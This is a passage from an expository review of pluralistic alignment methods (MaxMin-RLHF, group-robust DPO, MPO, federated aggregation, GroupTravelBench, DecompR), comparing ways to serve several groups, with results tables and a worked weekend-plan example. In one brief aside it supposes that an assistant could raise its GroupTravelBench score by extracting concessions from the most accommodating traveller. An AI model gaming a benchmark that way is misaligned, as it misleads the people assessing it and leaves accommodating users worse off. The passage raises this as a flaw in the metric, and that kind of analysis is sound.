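Choosing questions well helped everyone, including the worst-represented. Doubling the target group's weight helped that group and slightly hurt the others. Without this extra weight, lowering ρ from 1 to −5 raised the score of the worst-represented tenth by less than 0.3 points in each of the four main datasets. The gain was small partly because of the 0.5 added to each person's accuracy, which has the same effect as the constant in the Nash product. At ρ = −5, a question to someone with an accuracy of 0.77 counts 1.8 times as much as one to someone with 0.90. Without the constant, it would count 2.5 times as much.

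Ding and colleagues then trained language models on the labels. With the second set of priorities, training on AI labels alone gave worse predictions on average than training on real labels alone, and the 20% of real labels closed 75% to 86% of that gap. But in the two datasets where they varied the priorities, asking more informative questions mattered more than the choice of welfare function. Changing the priorities changed the trained models' scores by at most 0.13 points, while the advantage over random questions was at least 0.37 points. Accurate labels don't guarantee a good outcome, since an assistant could understand Ben perfectly and still choose A every weekend.

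All of these methods assume that people answer honestly. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that people can gain by misreporting their preferences under existing methods, including Zhong and colleagues'. It also proves that any method that removes this incentive achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total welfare in the worst case, where k is the number of people.

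## What happened when language models were trained for the worst-off group?

Once developers have a separate reward model for each group of people, they can train a language model to help whichever group gets the least. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, began this line of work. Their objective is maxmin with the usual RLHF penalty for moving away from the reference policy π₀:

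maximise (the lowest expected reward of any group) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

### Finding the groups and helping the one that is behind

Developers often know which comparisons came from the same person, but not which people have similar tastes. Chakraborty and colleagues find the groups by *expectation-maximisation*, which alternates between guessing who belongs together and fitting a model to each guess:

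1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each person to the reward model that makes their recorded choices most probable.
3. Refit each reward model to the comparisons of the people assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

Suppose one reward model gives Ben's three recorded choices probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and another gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The products are 0.504 and 0.12, so Ben joins the first model's group.

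Training the policy then repeats two steps. The first calculates each group's average reward under the current policy and picks the group with the lowest. The second changes the policy a little to raise that group's reward, using *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each change. With Ana and Ben as the two groups and no KL penalty, both average rewards would settle near 3.43, the maxmin value.

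### The first experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues first trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. In their data, 80% of the simulated users preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. A model trained on a single reward wrote positive reviews but did not keep them short. The maxmin model wrote reviews that were both positive and short.

This was an easy test because the two groups' wishes hardly conflicted. The majority was nearly indifferent to length and the minority was nearly indifferent to sentiment, so a short, positive review suited everyone, whereas no plan suits both Ana and Ben.

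The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a chat model with seven billion parameters, and three datasets, each with two groups of users who wanted different kinds of answers. GPT-4 simulated all the users. Each group had 30 users for training and 10 for testing. After four rounds, expectation-maximisation had assigned every user to the correct group.

Chakraborty and colleagues measured the effect of pooling by fitting a single reward model to data with different proportions of the two groups. The table shows how often the model correctly predicted each group's choices on one of the datasets.

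| Ratio of users | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At a majority-to-minority ratio of 10 to 1, the reward model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss would, and most of the drop in accuracy has already occurred at 2 to 1. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reports the same kind of failure in another controlled dataset and also traces it to the reward-learning step.

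They then trained the chat model and had GPT-4 judge its answers against those of the original Tulu2-7B, using each group's preferences. The next table shows how often the trained model won. "Group B" is the minority in the last column.

| Dataset | Group | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, 1 to 1 | Single reward, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | A | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| P1 | B | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
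| P2 | A | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| P2 | B | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| P3 | A | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| P3 | B | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1, training with a single reward left the minority worse off than the original model did. MaxMin-RLHF did 10 to 15 points better for the minority, with no loss for the majority.

However, part of this advantage probably comes from the data. As Chakraborty and colleagues describe the set-up, the two maxmin reward models learned from equal numbers of users in each group. The single reward model trained at a 1-to-1 ratio is therefore a fairer comparison, and maxmin's lead over it for group B is only 2 to 8 points. The evaluation also used just 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. No single row would be convincing on its own, although maxmin leads the 1-to-1 model in all six.

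The simulated users make the clustering look easier than it would be in practice. GPT-4 followed a written description of each group's taste, whereas real people are less consistent and don't fall neatly into two groups. A small minority may also provide too few comparisons to estimate its reward. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) makes this criticism of MaxMin-RLHF and proposes learning features that all groups share, much like the shared directions in Zhong and colleagues' method. Estimation errors matter more for maxmin than for an average, because a badly estimated reward can determine the whole policy if it is the lowest.

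### The impossibility theorem

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove what they call an impossibility result for training with one reward. A group's *alignment gap* is the difference between the score it would get from a model trained for that group alone and the score it gets from the shared model. Both scores are the group's expected reward minus the KL penalty. If developers fit one reward to everyone's comparisons, a group's gap is at least

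constant × ε × (1 − η)

where η is the group's share of the population and ε measures how unusual its preferences are. With two groups of 80% and 20%, this bound is four times as high for the minority. The outline of the proof suggests that ε × (1 − η) should be squared, which would usually make the bound weaker but raise that ratio to 16.

The theorem shows that pooling is especially bad for small groups with unusual tastes, but not that maxmin avoids the problem. It compares the shared model with one made for a single group, and when two groups want different things, no shared policy can serve each group as well as its own model would.

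We can check this with Ana and Ben, leaving out the KL penalty. A policy made for Ana alone gives her 10, and one made for Ben alone gives him 4. The utilitarian sum leaves gaps of 0 for Ana and 4 for Ben, plan C leaves gaps of 4 and 1, and maxmin leaves gaps of 6.57 and 0.57. Maxmin does worst of the three when judged by the largest gap. The theorem supports keeping groups' rewards separate but doesn't establish how to combine them, so the case for maxmin must depend on a moral argument for helping the worst-off.

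### Worst-group training without a reward model

Training several reward models and then running reinforcement learning is expensive. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips both by training the language model directly on comparisons. It relies on the fact that, in standard RLHF, the best policy reveals the reward it was trained on:

reward = β × log(π / π₀) + a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt

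DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts π to make people's choices as probable as possible. Its loss is low when the model favours the responses people chose.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, changed the objective from the average loss to the loss of the worst group. Their algorithm gives every group a weight. Each time it draws a comparison from a group, it multiplies that group's weight by

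exp(step size × loss × total number of comparisons / number from that group)

and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. It then updates the model, with a larger change if the group's weight is high. Groups with high losses therefore get more and more attention, and the last factor compensates small groups for appearing less often. If only the final layer of the network is trained, the distance from the best worst-group loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of steps.

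In simulations with two groups, this method did better than ordinary training when one group's choices were harder to learn than the other's. When the groups differed only in size, giving more weight to the smaller group's comparisons worked almost as well. In some simulations, one version of the method overfitted and chose worse actions for the worst-served group than ordinary training did.

Ramesh and colleagues tested worst-group training on Gemma-2B, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each comparison paired a country's most popular answer, treated as the preferred one, with a random alternative. Over five runs, worst-group training lowered the highest loss of any country and raised the lowest accuracy. It mainly increased the weights of the second and fifth groups. If the groups follow the order in which the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and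 Japan. Japan had the most data, so in that case the worst-served group is not always a minority.

But every prompt named the country whose opinion the model should give, so the model could answer differently for each. The countries were not really sharing an assistant. They competed for the model's limited capacity, whereas Ana and Ben have to spend the weekend together.

A group can also have a high loss without being badly off. The lowest possible average DPO loss is 0.20 for a group that splits 95 to 5 on every question, and 0.67 for one that splits 60 to 40. Worst-group training would keep prioritizing the second group even when its loss could go no lower.

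### Combining models that are already trained

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, start from a separate model for each preference and combine them without any further reinforcement learning. The combined model gives each response a probability proportional to

π₁^λ₁ × π₂^λ₂ × … × πₖ^λₖ

where the weights λ add up to 1. A response needs a reasonable probability under every model with a substantial weight, so the combination favours responses that several models find acceptable. An algorithm finds the weights by sampling responses from the reference policy and measuring how much the models overlap on them.

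The method corrects a weakness of raw maxmin. If one group's rewards are the lowest for every response, the other groups have no influence. Wang and colleagues point out that developers therefore have to normalise the rewards first.

The KL penalty can cause this problem even when nobody's rewards are always lowest. Suppose the reference policy picks the three weekend plans equally often and β is 5. A model trained for Ben alone would pick A 20% of the time, B 44% and C 36%, giving Ben an average of 2.85 and Ana 4.15. Ben's average is still the lower one, and no other policy improves his score once the penalty is included, so raw maxmin selects Ben's model and Ana's preferences don't affect the result.

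MPO avoids this by subtracting a different number from each group's reward:

β × log(average of exp(reward / β) under the reference policy)

This is the highest score the group could get from a model of its own. After the subtraction, the group with the largest alignment gap has the lowest score, so MPO in effect minimises the largest gap in Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem. In the example, Ana's model gets a weight of 0.49 and Ben's 0.51. The combined model picks A 40% of the time, B 23% and C 37%, which gives averages of 6.23 and 2.03.

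Now both of them influence the result, but Ben gets less than the 2.33 he would have had from the reference policy, so equalising the gaps can leave someone worse off than no preference training would.

Wang and colleagues tested MPO on Qwen 2.5-7B, using three qualities (helpfulness, harmlessness and humour) in place of three groups of people. They compared it with MaxMin-RLHF and with Reward Soups, which here combined the three separate models with equal weights. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged the answers against the reference model's. The table shows each model's win rate on the quality where it did worst.

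| Method | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MPO | 46.3% | 53.1% |
| Reward Soups | 44.8% | 50.0% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6% | 46.1% |

MaxMin-RLHF had the worst result for the worst-off group, although it was the only method here that directly trained for the lowest reward. One likely reason is that it used ready-made reward models from the internet, while the models behind MPO were trained on the dataset's comparisons. Training an assistant to raise the lowest predicted reward won't necessarily raise the lowest real one. At β = 0.1, all three methods also made the model less helpful than before.

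MPO requires much less training, but developers need to keep all the separate models in memory and find the weights again whenever they add a preference.

### Does taking the minimum help the worst-off?

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, compared several ways of combining groups' rewards in the same training procedure. In *federated* training, each group keeps its own data. The server sends out the model's responses, and each group sends back only scores.

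The groups were countries in an international survey with 2,554 questions. Gemma-2B had to predict how a typical group would answer, and a small preference model scored each prediction against each country's likely answers. The prompt didn't name a country, so all the countries shared one prediction.

The server combined the scores by taking their average, minimum or maximum, or by an adaptive rule. The adaptive rule keeps a running average of each country's scores and gives more weight to countries with lower averages. A country whose running average is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. When all the scores are similar, the rule switches to a plain average.

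The clearest results come from a task where the model ranked possible answers. The scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and correct top positions count for more. "Evenness" is 1 when all countries score the same.

| Rule used in training | Average country | Worst-served country | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
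| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.91 |

Training on the minimum gave the lowest score for the worst-served country, and training on the average gave the highest. The differences are small, but they don't support using the minimum. In their discussion, Srewa and colleagues say the adaptive rule scored 0.61 for the worst-served country, but their table gives 0.61 as the rule's average score.

The minimum rule may have performed poorly for two reasons. It uses only the lowest of the countries' scores for each response, and it takes that minimum for each response separately, whereas MaxMin-RLHF first averages each group's rewards. For Ana and Ben, the minimum on a single weekend is 0 under plans A and B and 3 under plan C, so the rule would choose plan C every weekend instead of mixing C and B.

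Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki followed up with a larger comparison in *APPA* (2026). They used three language models, added a survey of demographic groups in the United States and made the adaptive rule switch to a plain average less readily. The revised rule improved the worst-served group's score by up to 28% compared with averaging. When the models predicted the spread of answers in each country, the rule produced the highest average score and the highest score for the worst-served country in all three models.

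The minimum rule did better in a few cases. When Llama-3.2-3B ranked answers for the American groups, the worst-served group scored 0.294 with the minimum rule and 0.285 with the adaptive one. But the average group scored 0.434 instead of 0.499, a loss about seven times as large as the worst-served group's gain.

Both studies suggest that gradually shifting weight towards groups that are behind works better than following one group at a time, but the evidence is limited. In *APPA*, the same preference model provided both the training scores and the standard for the final test, so some of the improvement may come from learning that model's mistakes. Predicting people's survey answers is also quite different from giving them help they value.

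Tests with real people's feedback have had other goals. Two of them use PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models that includes people's ratings and demographic details. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses it to study training on representative panels, modelled on citizens' assemblies chosen by lot. *MixDPO* (2026) allows for differences in how strongly people hold their preferences. On PRISM, it raised a small model's win rate from 51.1% with ordinary DPO to 59.6% or 62.3%, depending on the version, and represented subgroups' preferences better. Both methods are useful alternatives to pooling, but neither trains for the lowest reward, so the results don't show how maxmin would work for real people who disagree.

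### Maximising the smallest relative improvement

Even with perfect rewards, raw maxmin follows whichever group has the lowest scores, including a group that can hardly gain anything, like the hard-to-please Cy. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, propose comparing groups by how much of their possible improvement they get:

relative improvement = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest error possible for that group)

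A group scores 0% if the model is no better for it than a simple baseline and 100% if the model is as good as one made for that group alone. The rule maximises the lowest of these percentages. For two groups, this is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, with the baseline as the disagreement point. For more than two groups, Han and colleagues use Imai's version.

They also show that other worst-group methods correspond to different bargaining rules. We can compare these rules for Ana and Ben using a baseline reference policy that picks the three plans equally often, which gives Ana 5.33 and Ben 2.33. From there, Ana can gain at most 4.67 and Ben at most 1.67.

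| Rule | Ana | Ben | Ana's relative improvement | Ben's relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the lowest utility | 3.43 | 3.43 | −41% | 66% |
| Maximise the smallest gain | 6 | 3 | 14% | 40% |
| Minimise the largest gap | 7.71 | 1.71 | 51% | −37% |
| Maximise the smallest relative improvement | 6.39 | 2.71 | 23% | 23% |

Raw maxmin makes Ana worse off than the baseline because her utility starts out higher. Minimising the largest gap, as MPO does, makes Ben worse off because he has less to lose in absolute terms. Maximising the smallest relative improvement can't harm either of them, because keeping the baseline would give everyone 0%, and any policy that gave someone a negative percentage would have a lower minimum. Han and colleagues prove this for any number of groups, provided the baseline is one of the available options.

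Their measure of possible improvement differs slightly from the ideal point used earlier, which excluded outcomes that leave the other person below the baseline. With that ideal point, the result would be (6.27, 2.8).

Han and colleagues tested the rule on income predictions, not on language models. They used 2018 census survey data on full-time workers in all 50 American states. In each state, they divided workers into two groups by sex or by race and predicted income from one of four characteristics: age, education, marital status or whether the person was the householder. This gave 400 cases.

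The two groups had similar room for improvement in only 27% of cases, and in 26% one group had more than twice as much as the other. In North Dakota, the paper's most striking example, age was about ten times as useful for predicting the incomes of non-white workers as those of white workers. Minimising the largest gap gave non-white workers a relative improvement of 82% and white workers −74%, so a model that ignored age and predicted the same income for everyone would have served white workers better. The new rule gave both groups a relative improvement of 57%.

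The −74% results from comparing absolute gaps. If white workers could improve by 1 unit and non-white workers by 10, the two groups fall short by 1.74 and 1.8 units. The rule treats these shortfalls as nearly equal, although the first is larger than white workers' entire possible improvement.

For a language model, another advantage of relative improvement is that it does not depend on the zero point or scale of the learned rewards, though the choice of baseline still matters.

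The percentages are also hard to estimate for a group with little room for improvement, because a small error in the denominator changes the result a lot. Under Han and colleagues' bound, the same accuracy takes about 100 times as much data if the smallest possible improvement is a tenth as large. Like other ways of rescaling rewards to each group's range, the rule treats mild preferences as if they were strong.

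To try the rule in RLHF, developers would have to train a separate model for each group to find the best result that group could get. MPO already requires such models, so the same experiment could compare both rules. Han and colleagues' statistical guarantees wouldn't apply, because they don't cover models with as many parameters as modern neural networks.

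## What happened when assistants were trained to balance several people at once?

MaxMin-RLHF and similar methods train a model to raise the score of whichever group has the lowest. Other researchers have built systems that produce one answer for a small group. The rules for choosing that answer include maximizing the members' total score, maximizing the lowest member's score (maxmin), and applying ideas from bargaining. The researchers have tested these systems on political statements and holiday plans.

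### Statements that a group can accept

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained a language model with 70 billion parameters, Chinchilla, to write statements that people with different opinions could accept. Groups of four or five people in the United Kingdom each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. The trained system then worked in four steps:

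1. The language model read the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements.
2. A reward model read one person's opinion and one candidate, and predicted how much that person would agree with it. It repeated this for every person and every candidate.
3. A welfare function combined the predictions for each candidate into one score.
4. The group saw the candidate with the highest score, and each person rated their agreement from 1 to 7.

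The welfare functions in step 3 are the power means described earlier, which range from the average to the minimum. Bakker and colleagues drew the exponent at random when they collected training data, so that the system would work with any of these functions. They could then switch functions without retraining.

When the system used the average as its welfare function, people preferred its statements to those of the same language model without fine-tuning in more than 70% of comparisons. They also preferred their favourite of its statements to the best opinion from another member of their group 65% of the time. On questions that divided a group, the system found a statement that everybody at least somewhat agreed with in 41% of cases, compared with 32% when the fine-tuned model's statements went to the group without steps 2 and 3. Its statements also reflected the opinions of the particular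 people in the group. When the system left out somebody's opinion without telling them, that person's agreement was about half a point lower than that of the people it included.

In a separate experiment, Bakker and colleagues compared the average, the Nash product and the minimum as ways to pick statements. They expected each function to pick the statements that did best by its own measure, but none did. The only reliable difference in average or minimum agreement was the opposite of what they expected, with statements picked by the average having higher minimum agreement than those picked by the minimum.

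Bakker and colleagues suggest that choosing what suits the group best on average already helps the people who agree least. One of their examples, on whether to ban smoking in the home, shows how this can happen.

| Source of the statement | Four people's ratings | Average | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 16, by predicted average | 5, 7, 3, 7 | 5.5 | 735 | 3 |
| Fine-tuned model, no selection | 4, 6, 2, 4 | 4 | 192 | 2 |
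| Original model with examples | 2, 3, 6, 3 | 3.5 | 108 | 2 |

The first statement is the best by all three measures, although it opposes a ban and the person who gave it a 3 wanted one. A statement can include exceptions and qualifications that make it only slightly worse for the other people, so the functions are less likely to favor different options than when Ana and Ben choose a weekend. About half the questions in the main evaluation didn't divide the group at all.

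The reward model's scores may also have failed to show who was worst off. The model was trained on comparisons, which don't determine the zero point of each person's scale, and Bakker and colleagues assumed for simplicity that scores were comparable between people. If they weren't, averaging the scores would still work, but taking the minimum could pick out the wrong person. This would explain why the minimum did badly even on the measure it was meant to improve. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the choice of welfare function doesn't matter, especially for people whose interests really conflict.

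### Replacing welfare functions with an election

Google DeepMind's next system, the Habermas Machine, dropped welfare functions. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), it predicts how each person would rank the candidate statements and uses those rankings to simulate an election. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) identifies the voting rule as the Schulze method, which compares the candidates in pairs. People then rank the four leading statements themselves and can criticise the winner so that the system can revise it.

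The experiments in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) had 5,734 participants, who preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* reports that they did so in 56% of cases. The system's statements presented the majority's position better than the mediators' did, but there was no significant difference in how well they included the minority's position.

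An election needs only each person's order of preference, so it avoids the problem of the missing zero and unit. But it ignores how much people care, and it can't help a couple with opposite tastes. If Ana ranks the weekend plans A, C, B and Ben ranks them B, C, A, every pair of plans ties at one vote each. In a larger group, the same majority could win every time. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* points out that designers could change the voting rule to give a minority more influence.

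*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) returns to the maxmin objective. Its algorithms compare possible continuations while a statement is being written, rather than choosing among finished statements. They estimate how badly the statement fits each person's views using perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model, and try to minimize the highest value. The paper's comparison with the Habermas Machine also scores the final statements by perplexity, which the Habermas Machine wasn't designed to lower. A good score doesn't establish that the least satisfied person would like the statement better.

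### Reaching a power mean through weighted sums

Choosing among 16 candidates takes little compute, but the result can be no better than the best response the model happens to write. Training the model on the combined score would avoid this limit, but would require a new training run whenever the welfare function changed. In *Projection Optimization*, Xiong and Singh (2025) propose a method that needs less compute for models trained on several qualities or for several groups.

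Their starting point is the shortcut that MPO also uses, combining separately trained models without any further training. It works only when the objective is a weighted sum, so Xiong and Singh approach other power means through a series of weighted sums:

1. Define a *target set*, containing every combination of average rewards whose power mean is at least some number c.
2. Combine the separate models with equal weights, and measure the average rewards that result.
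3. Find the nearest point in the target set. Rewards that are further below that point get more weight.
4. Average the new weights with the earlier ones, combine the models again and repeat.

Suppose the target for Ana and Ben is at least 3.43 each, the maxmin value. With equal weights, the assistant chooses plan A, which gives (10, 0). The nearest point in the target set is (10, 3.43), so all the weight moves to Ben and the assistant chooses plan B. The average over the two rounds is (5, 2), which is still too low for Ben, so he keeps all the weight in the third round. In the theoretical version of the method, the final policy mixes the policies from every round, and over many rounds its averages approach 3.43 for both people.

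The target has to be realistic. If the designer asked for 5 each, which no policy can provide, the nearest feasible outcome would be (4.70, 3.22), and Ben would get less than under maxmin. Xiong and Singh prove that the result is close to maxmin when c is close to the best achievable minimum, but developers don't know that minimum in advance and have to search for it.

Xiong and Singh tested the practical version with seven rounds on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, using ready-made reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. For the power mean with p = 0.5, the practical version came closer to the target than three other methods in 9 of 10 settings, though sometimes by a tiny margin. Training directly on the power mean was usually worst, probably because power means need positive rewards. In that comparison, they replaced negative rewards with zero, which removed the difference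 between very negative and slightly negative ones.

The maxmin results were mixed. On harmlessness and helpfulness, projection optimisation achieved a lowest reward of 0.03, compared with −0.14 for MaxMin-RLHF. On harmlessness and humour, MaxMin-RLHF did better, with 1.15 against 1.10, but neither method reached the target of 1.5.

Xiong and Singh also simulated two groups that judged the same responses by different rules, one using the power mean with p = 0.5 and the other using the minimum. Their method searched for a policy that came as close as possible to meeting both groups' targets. It came closer than a variant of MaxMin-RLHF in 7 of 10 settings.

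The main advantage is that if a group's priorities change, developers only need to find new weights for models they already have. But the experiments balanced qualities of a response rather than the preferences of real people, and the lack of a natural zero point for rewards remains a problem. The theory assumes that every reward has the same known average under some baseline policy. The choice of that average affects the outcome in the same way as the constant that Zhong and colleagues add to make utilities positive.

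### Planning a trip for a group

Group travel planning is closer to what a shared assistant does, because several people have to follow one plan. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 650 trips for groups of two to six people, such as families and coworkers. The trips last two to seven days and use real attractions, hotels, restaurants and ticket prices in China.

Each traveller has a private table of preferences at four levels: must, prefer, avoid and reject. A language model plays the travellers in a group chat. Each first reveals one to three preferences, then speaks only when the assistant addresses them or someone violates a strong preference. The assistant therefore has to ask what people want, notice conflicts and propose compromises. It can also split the party for part of the trip, but this lowers its score. More than three quarters of the tasks contain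 at least one conflict.

Fixed rules produce four scores for the final plan:

- *Preference completeness* is the share of people's preferences that the assistant identified correctly.
- *Group utility* is the average of the travellers' scores, minus any penalty for splitting up. A traveller gains or loses 2 points for each strong preference that the plan satisfies or violates, and 1 point for each weak one.
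- *Group fairness* is 100 × the lowest traveller's score / the highest traveller's score.
- *Plan validity* is the share of plans that pass all nine checks of practical matters such as transport, lodging, scheduling and costs.

The table shows five of the nine models that Cheng and colleagues tested.

| Model | Group utility | Group fairness | Preferences identified | Valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
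| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10.47 | 54.2 | 64% | 8% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 9.66 | 52.1 | 31% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 8.63 | 44.9 | 30% | 12% |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.21 | 48.1 | 31% | 1% |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 5.72 | 47.6 | 22% | 0% |

No model produced valid plans more than 12% of the time, but one missing cost can make a plan invalid, so this figure doesn't measure how well the models handle conflict. The tests also didn't include the strongest models of late 2026. The low scores for identifying preferences are more relevant here, because most of the models found less than a third of what people wanted, and even a perfect welfare function would have had poor information to work with. GPT-5.1 had the second-best score from a language model that judged the conversations but came fifth in group utility, which suggests that an assistant can mediate politely and still produce a plan that serves people badly.

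A serious flaw in the fairness score is that it can rise when the best-off person loses utility and nobody gains. Plan C gives Ana 6 and Ben 3, for a fairness of 50. If the assistant made Ana's weekend worse so that she also got 3, fairness would rise to 100. The smallest model in the table scores higher for fairness than Qwen3.5-Plus, although its average utility is a third lower. Maxmin doesn't reward levelling down, because lowering Ana's utility can't raise the minimum.

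The ratio also depends on how many preferences each person has. Someone with a long list can collect more points than someone with a short one, so unequal scores don't necessarily mean that one person is less satisfied.

Group utility has a different weakness, because the benchmark scores the plan against people's preferences *after* any compromise they have accepted. If Ben agrees to give up something he said he must have, a plan that leaves it out no longer loses points. An assistant could therefore raise its score by getting concessions from whoever is most accommodating, whereas a fair assistant might make up for those concessions later.

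### Judges that change people's weights

Developers who train an assistant on such tasks need a reward for each plan, and they often get it by having another language model judge the plan. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* that this can make the weight each person gets in the decision depend on irrelevant details. Several of these researchers also worked on GroupTravelBench.

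They took 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people and rewrote each one 55 times without changing its content. Some versions, for example, discussed the travellers in a different order or moved the supporting evidence. Three language models then scored all the versions. For one plan with three travellers, changing only the order in which it discussed them raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 3.5 to 5.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores for the same plan ranged from 3.5 to 8.3.

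Part of the problem is that a judge giving one overall score has to decide both how satisfied each person would be and how much each person counts. Suppose a judge gives Ana and Ben equal weight, so that plan A scores 5 and plan C scores 4.5. If presenting the plans differently shifts the weights to 40% for Ana and 60% for Ben, plan A scores 4 and plan C scores 4.2, so the ranking reverses. A plan that gave both of them 3.43 would score the same with either set of weights. Zheng and colleagues prove that, in general, shifting weights cause larger errors when people's satisfaction is more unequal, which is when fairness matters most.

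The shifts were measured by having Gemini 3 Flash report a weight and a satisfaction score for each traveller. With two travellers, changes in the weights moved a plan's score by an average of 2.6% of the usual spread between versions. With eight, the average was 14%, and it reached 38% in the worst 5% of cases. These changes explained only 2% to 7% of the total variance, so most of the judges' instability came from the satisfaction scores themselves.

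As a remedy, Zheng and colleagues propose DecompR, which separates the two decisions. A fixed procedure sets each person's weight before the judge sees any plan, and the judge then assesses each person's satisfaction separately. As much of that assessment as possible comes from checks that don't need a judgement, such as whether a hotel exists or the trip stays within budget. The reward is the weighted sum of the satisfaction scores.

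The idea for the weights comes from Kalai and Smorodinsky. People who lose most by joining the group, compared with the best plan they could have alone, should get more weight. Calculating these losses would require planning a separate trip for everyone, so DecompR estimates how difficult each person's demands are to meet:

difficulty = strict demands + γ × softer preferences + β × conflicts with other people

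More restrictive demands count for more. The discounts γ and β are between 0 and 1. A person's weight is proportional to exp(difficulty / τ), so a lower τ favours the most demanding people more strongly. Zheng and colleagues give an example of three travellers with difficulties of 5, 3 and 1, whose weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 when τ is 2. They used τ = 5 in training, which would give the same travellers more similar weights of 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21.

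They then trained four copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, each on a different reward. The table shows the results on the 650 group trips.

| Reward used in training | Group utility | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| DecompR | 7.07 | 49.8 |
| One overall score from the judge | 6.50 | 46.4 |
| Scores for fixed aspects of quality | 6.31 | 46.6 |
| Checklist | 6.28 | 46.2 |
| No reinforcement learning | 6.17 | 48.1 |

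Every reward raised group utility, but only DecompR also raised fairness. Because both scores went up, the fairness gain is unlikely to have come from levelling down. The gain came from the medium and hard tasks, while on the easy ones the model was slightly less fair than before reinforcement learning.

On fairness, DecompR's lead over the judge's overall score grows from 2.7% on easy tasks to 11.2% on hard ones, but its lead on utility falls from 11.2% to 5.8%. Zheng and colleagues write that the advantage grows with difficulty, which is true of fairness but not of utility.

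It isn't clear that the weights caused the improvement. DecompR also checks more facts and assesses people one at a time, and no model in the comparison was trained with the same satisfaction scores but equal weights. When Zheng and colleagues measured the stability of scores for groups of eight, equal weights did as well as DecompR's. The variance between versions of a plan was 0.72 with equal weights and 0.75 with DecompR's, compared with 0.96 when the judge set the weights and 1.57 when it gave one overall score. Fixing the weights in advance is clearly useful, but there is much less evidence for DecompR's particular weights.

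DecompR was inspired by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but it also differs greatly from it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution equalises the fractions of their ideals that people get, whereas DecompR maximises a weighted sum, which can still leave somebody with nothing. Suppose a designer applied DecompR's original idea to Ana and Ben, with plan C as the shared plan. Plan C gives Ana 4 less than her favourite plan and Ben 1 less than his, so Ana gets more weight and the assistant plans A every weekend. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also favours Ana more than plan C does, but it plans A on only 13% of weekends.

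The practical version favours people who state more demands. Suppose each strict demand adds 1 to a person's difficulty, τ is 5, and the assistant applies the resulting weights to the utilities in the weekend example. If Ana and Ben state equally difficult demands, the assistant plans A. If Ben states two more strict demands than Ana, his utility gets about 1.5 times the weight of hers, and the assistant switches to C. If he states nine more, his utility gets just over six times the weight, and the assistant plans B every weekend.

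Some demands deserve this priority. A traveller who can't climb stairs has a stronger claim to a suitable hotel than someone who would like a nice view. But counting demands rewards people for being fussy, or for pretending to be, and it disadvantages anyone who is reluctant to ask for things. A designer could keep DecompR's separate satisfaction scores and replace the last step with a Nash product or a minimum. Zheng and colleagues didn't test this, although the experiment would take few resources.

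### Do models that negotiate reach a bargaining solution?

Two other training methods from 2026 are described as negotiation. In *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Qwen3-14B discussed dilemmas, such as whether a therapist should reveal a client's confession when an innocent person is in prison for the crime. Each copy represented one of two opposing priorities, in this example confidentiality and justice. They had up to seven rounds to agree on a course of action, and one copy then wrote up the result.

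GPT-4o mini judged whether the copies had agreed and scored the final text from 0 to 5 on *Collective Agency*, an objective that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. Discussions that ended without agreement scored 0. Training updated one copy to make its contributions to high-scoring discussions more likely.

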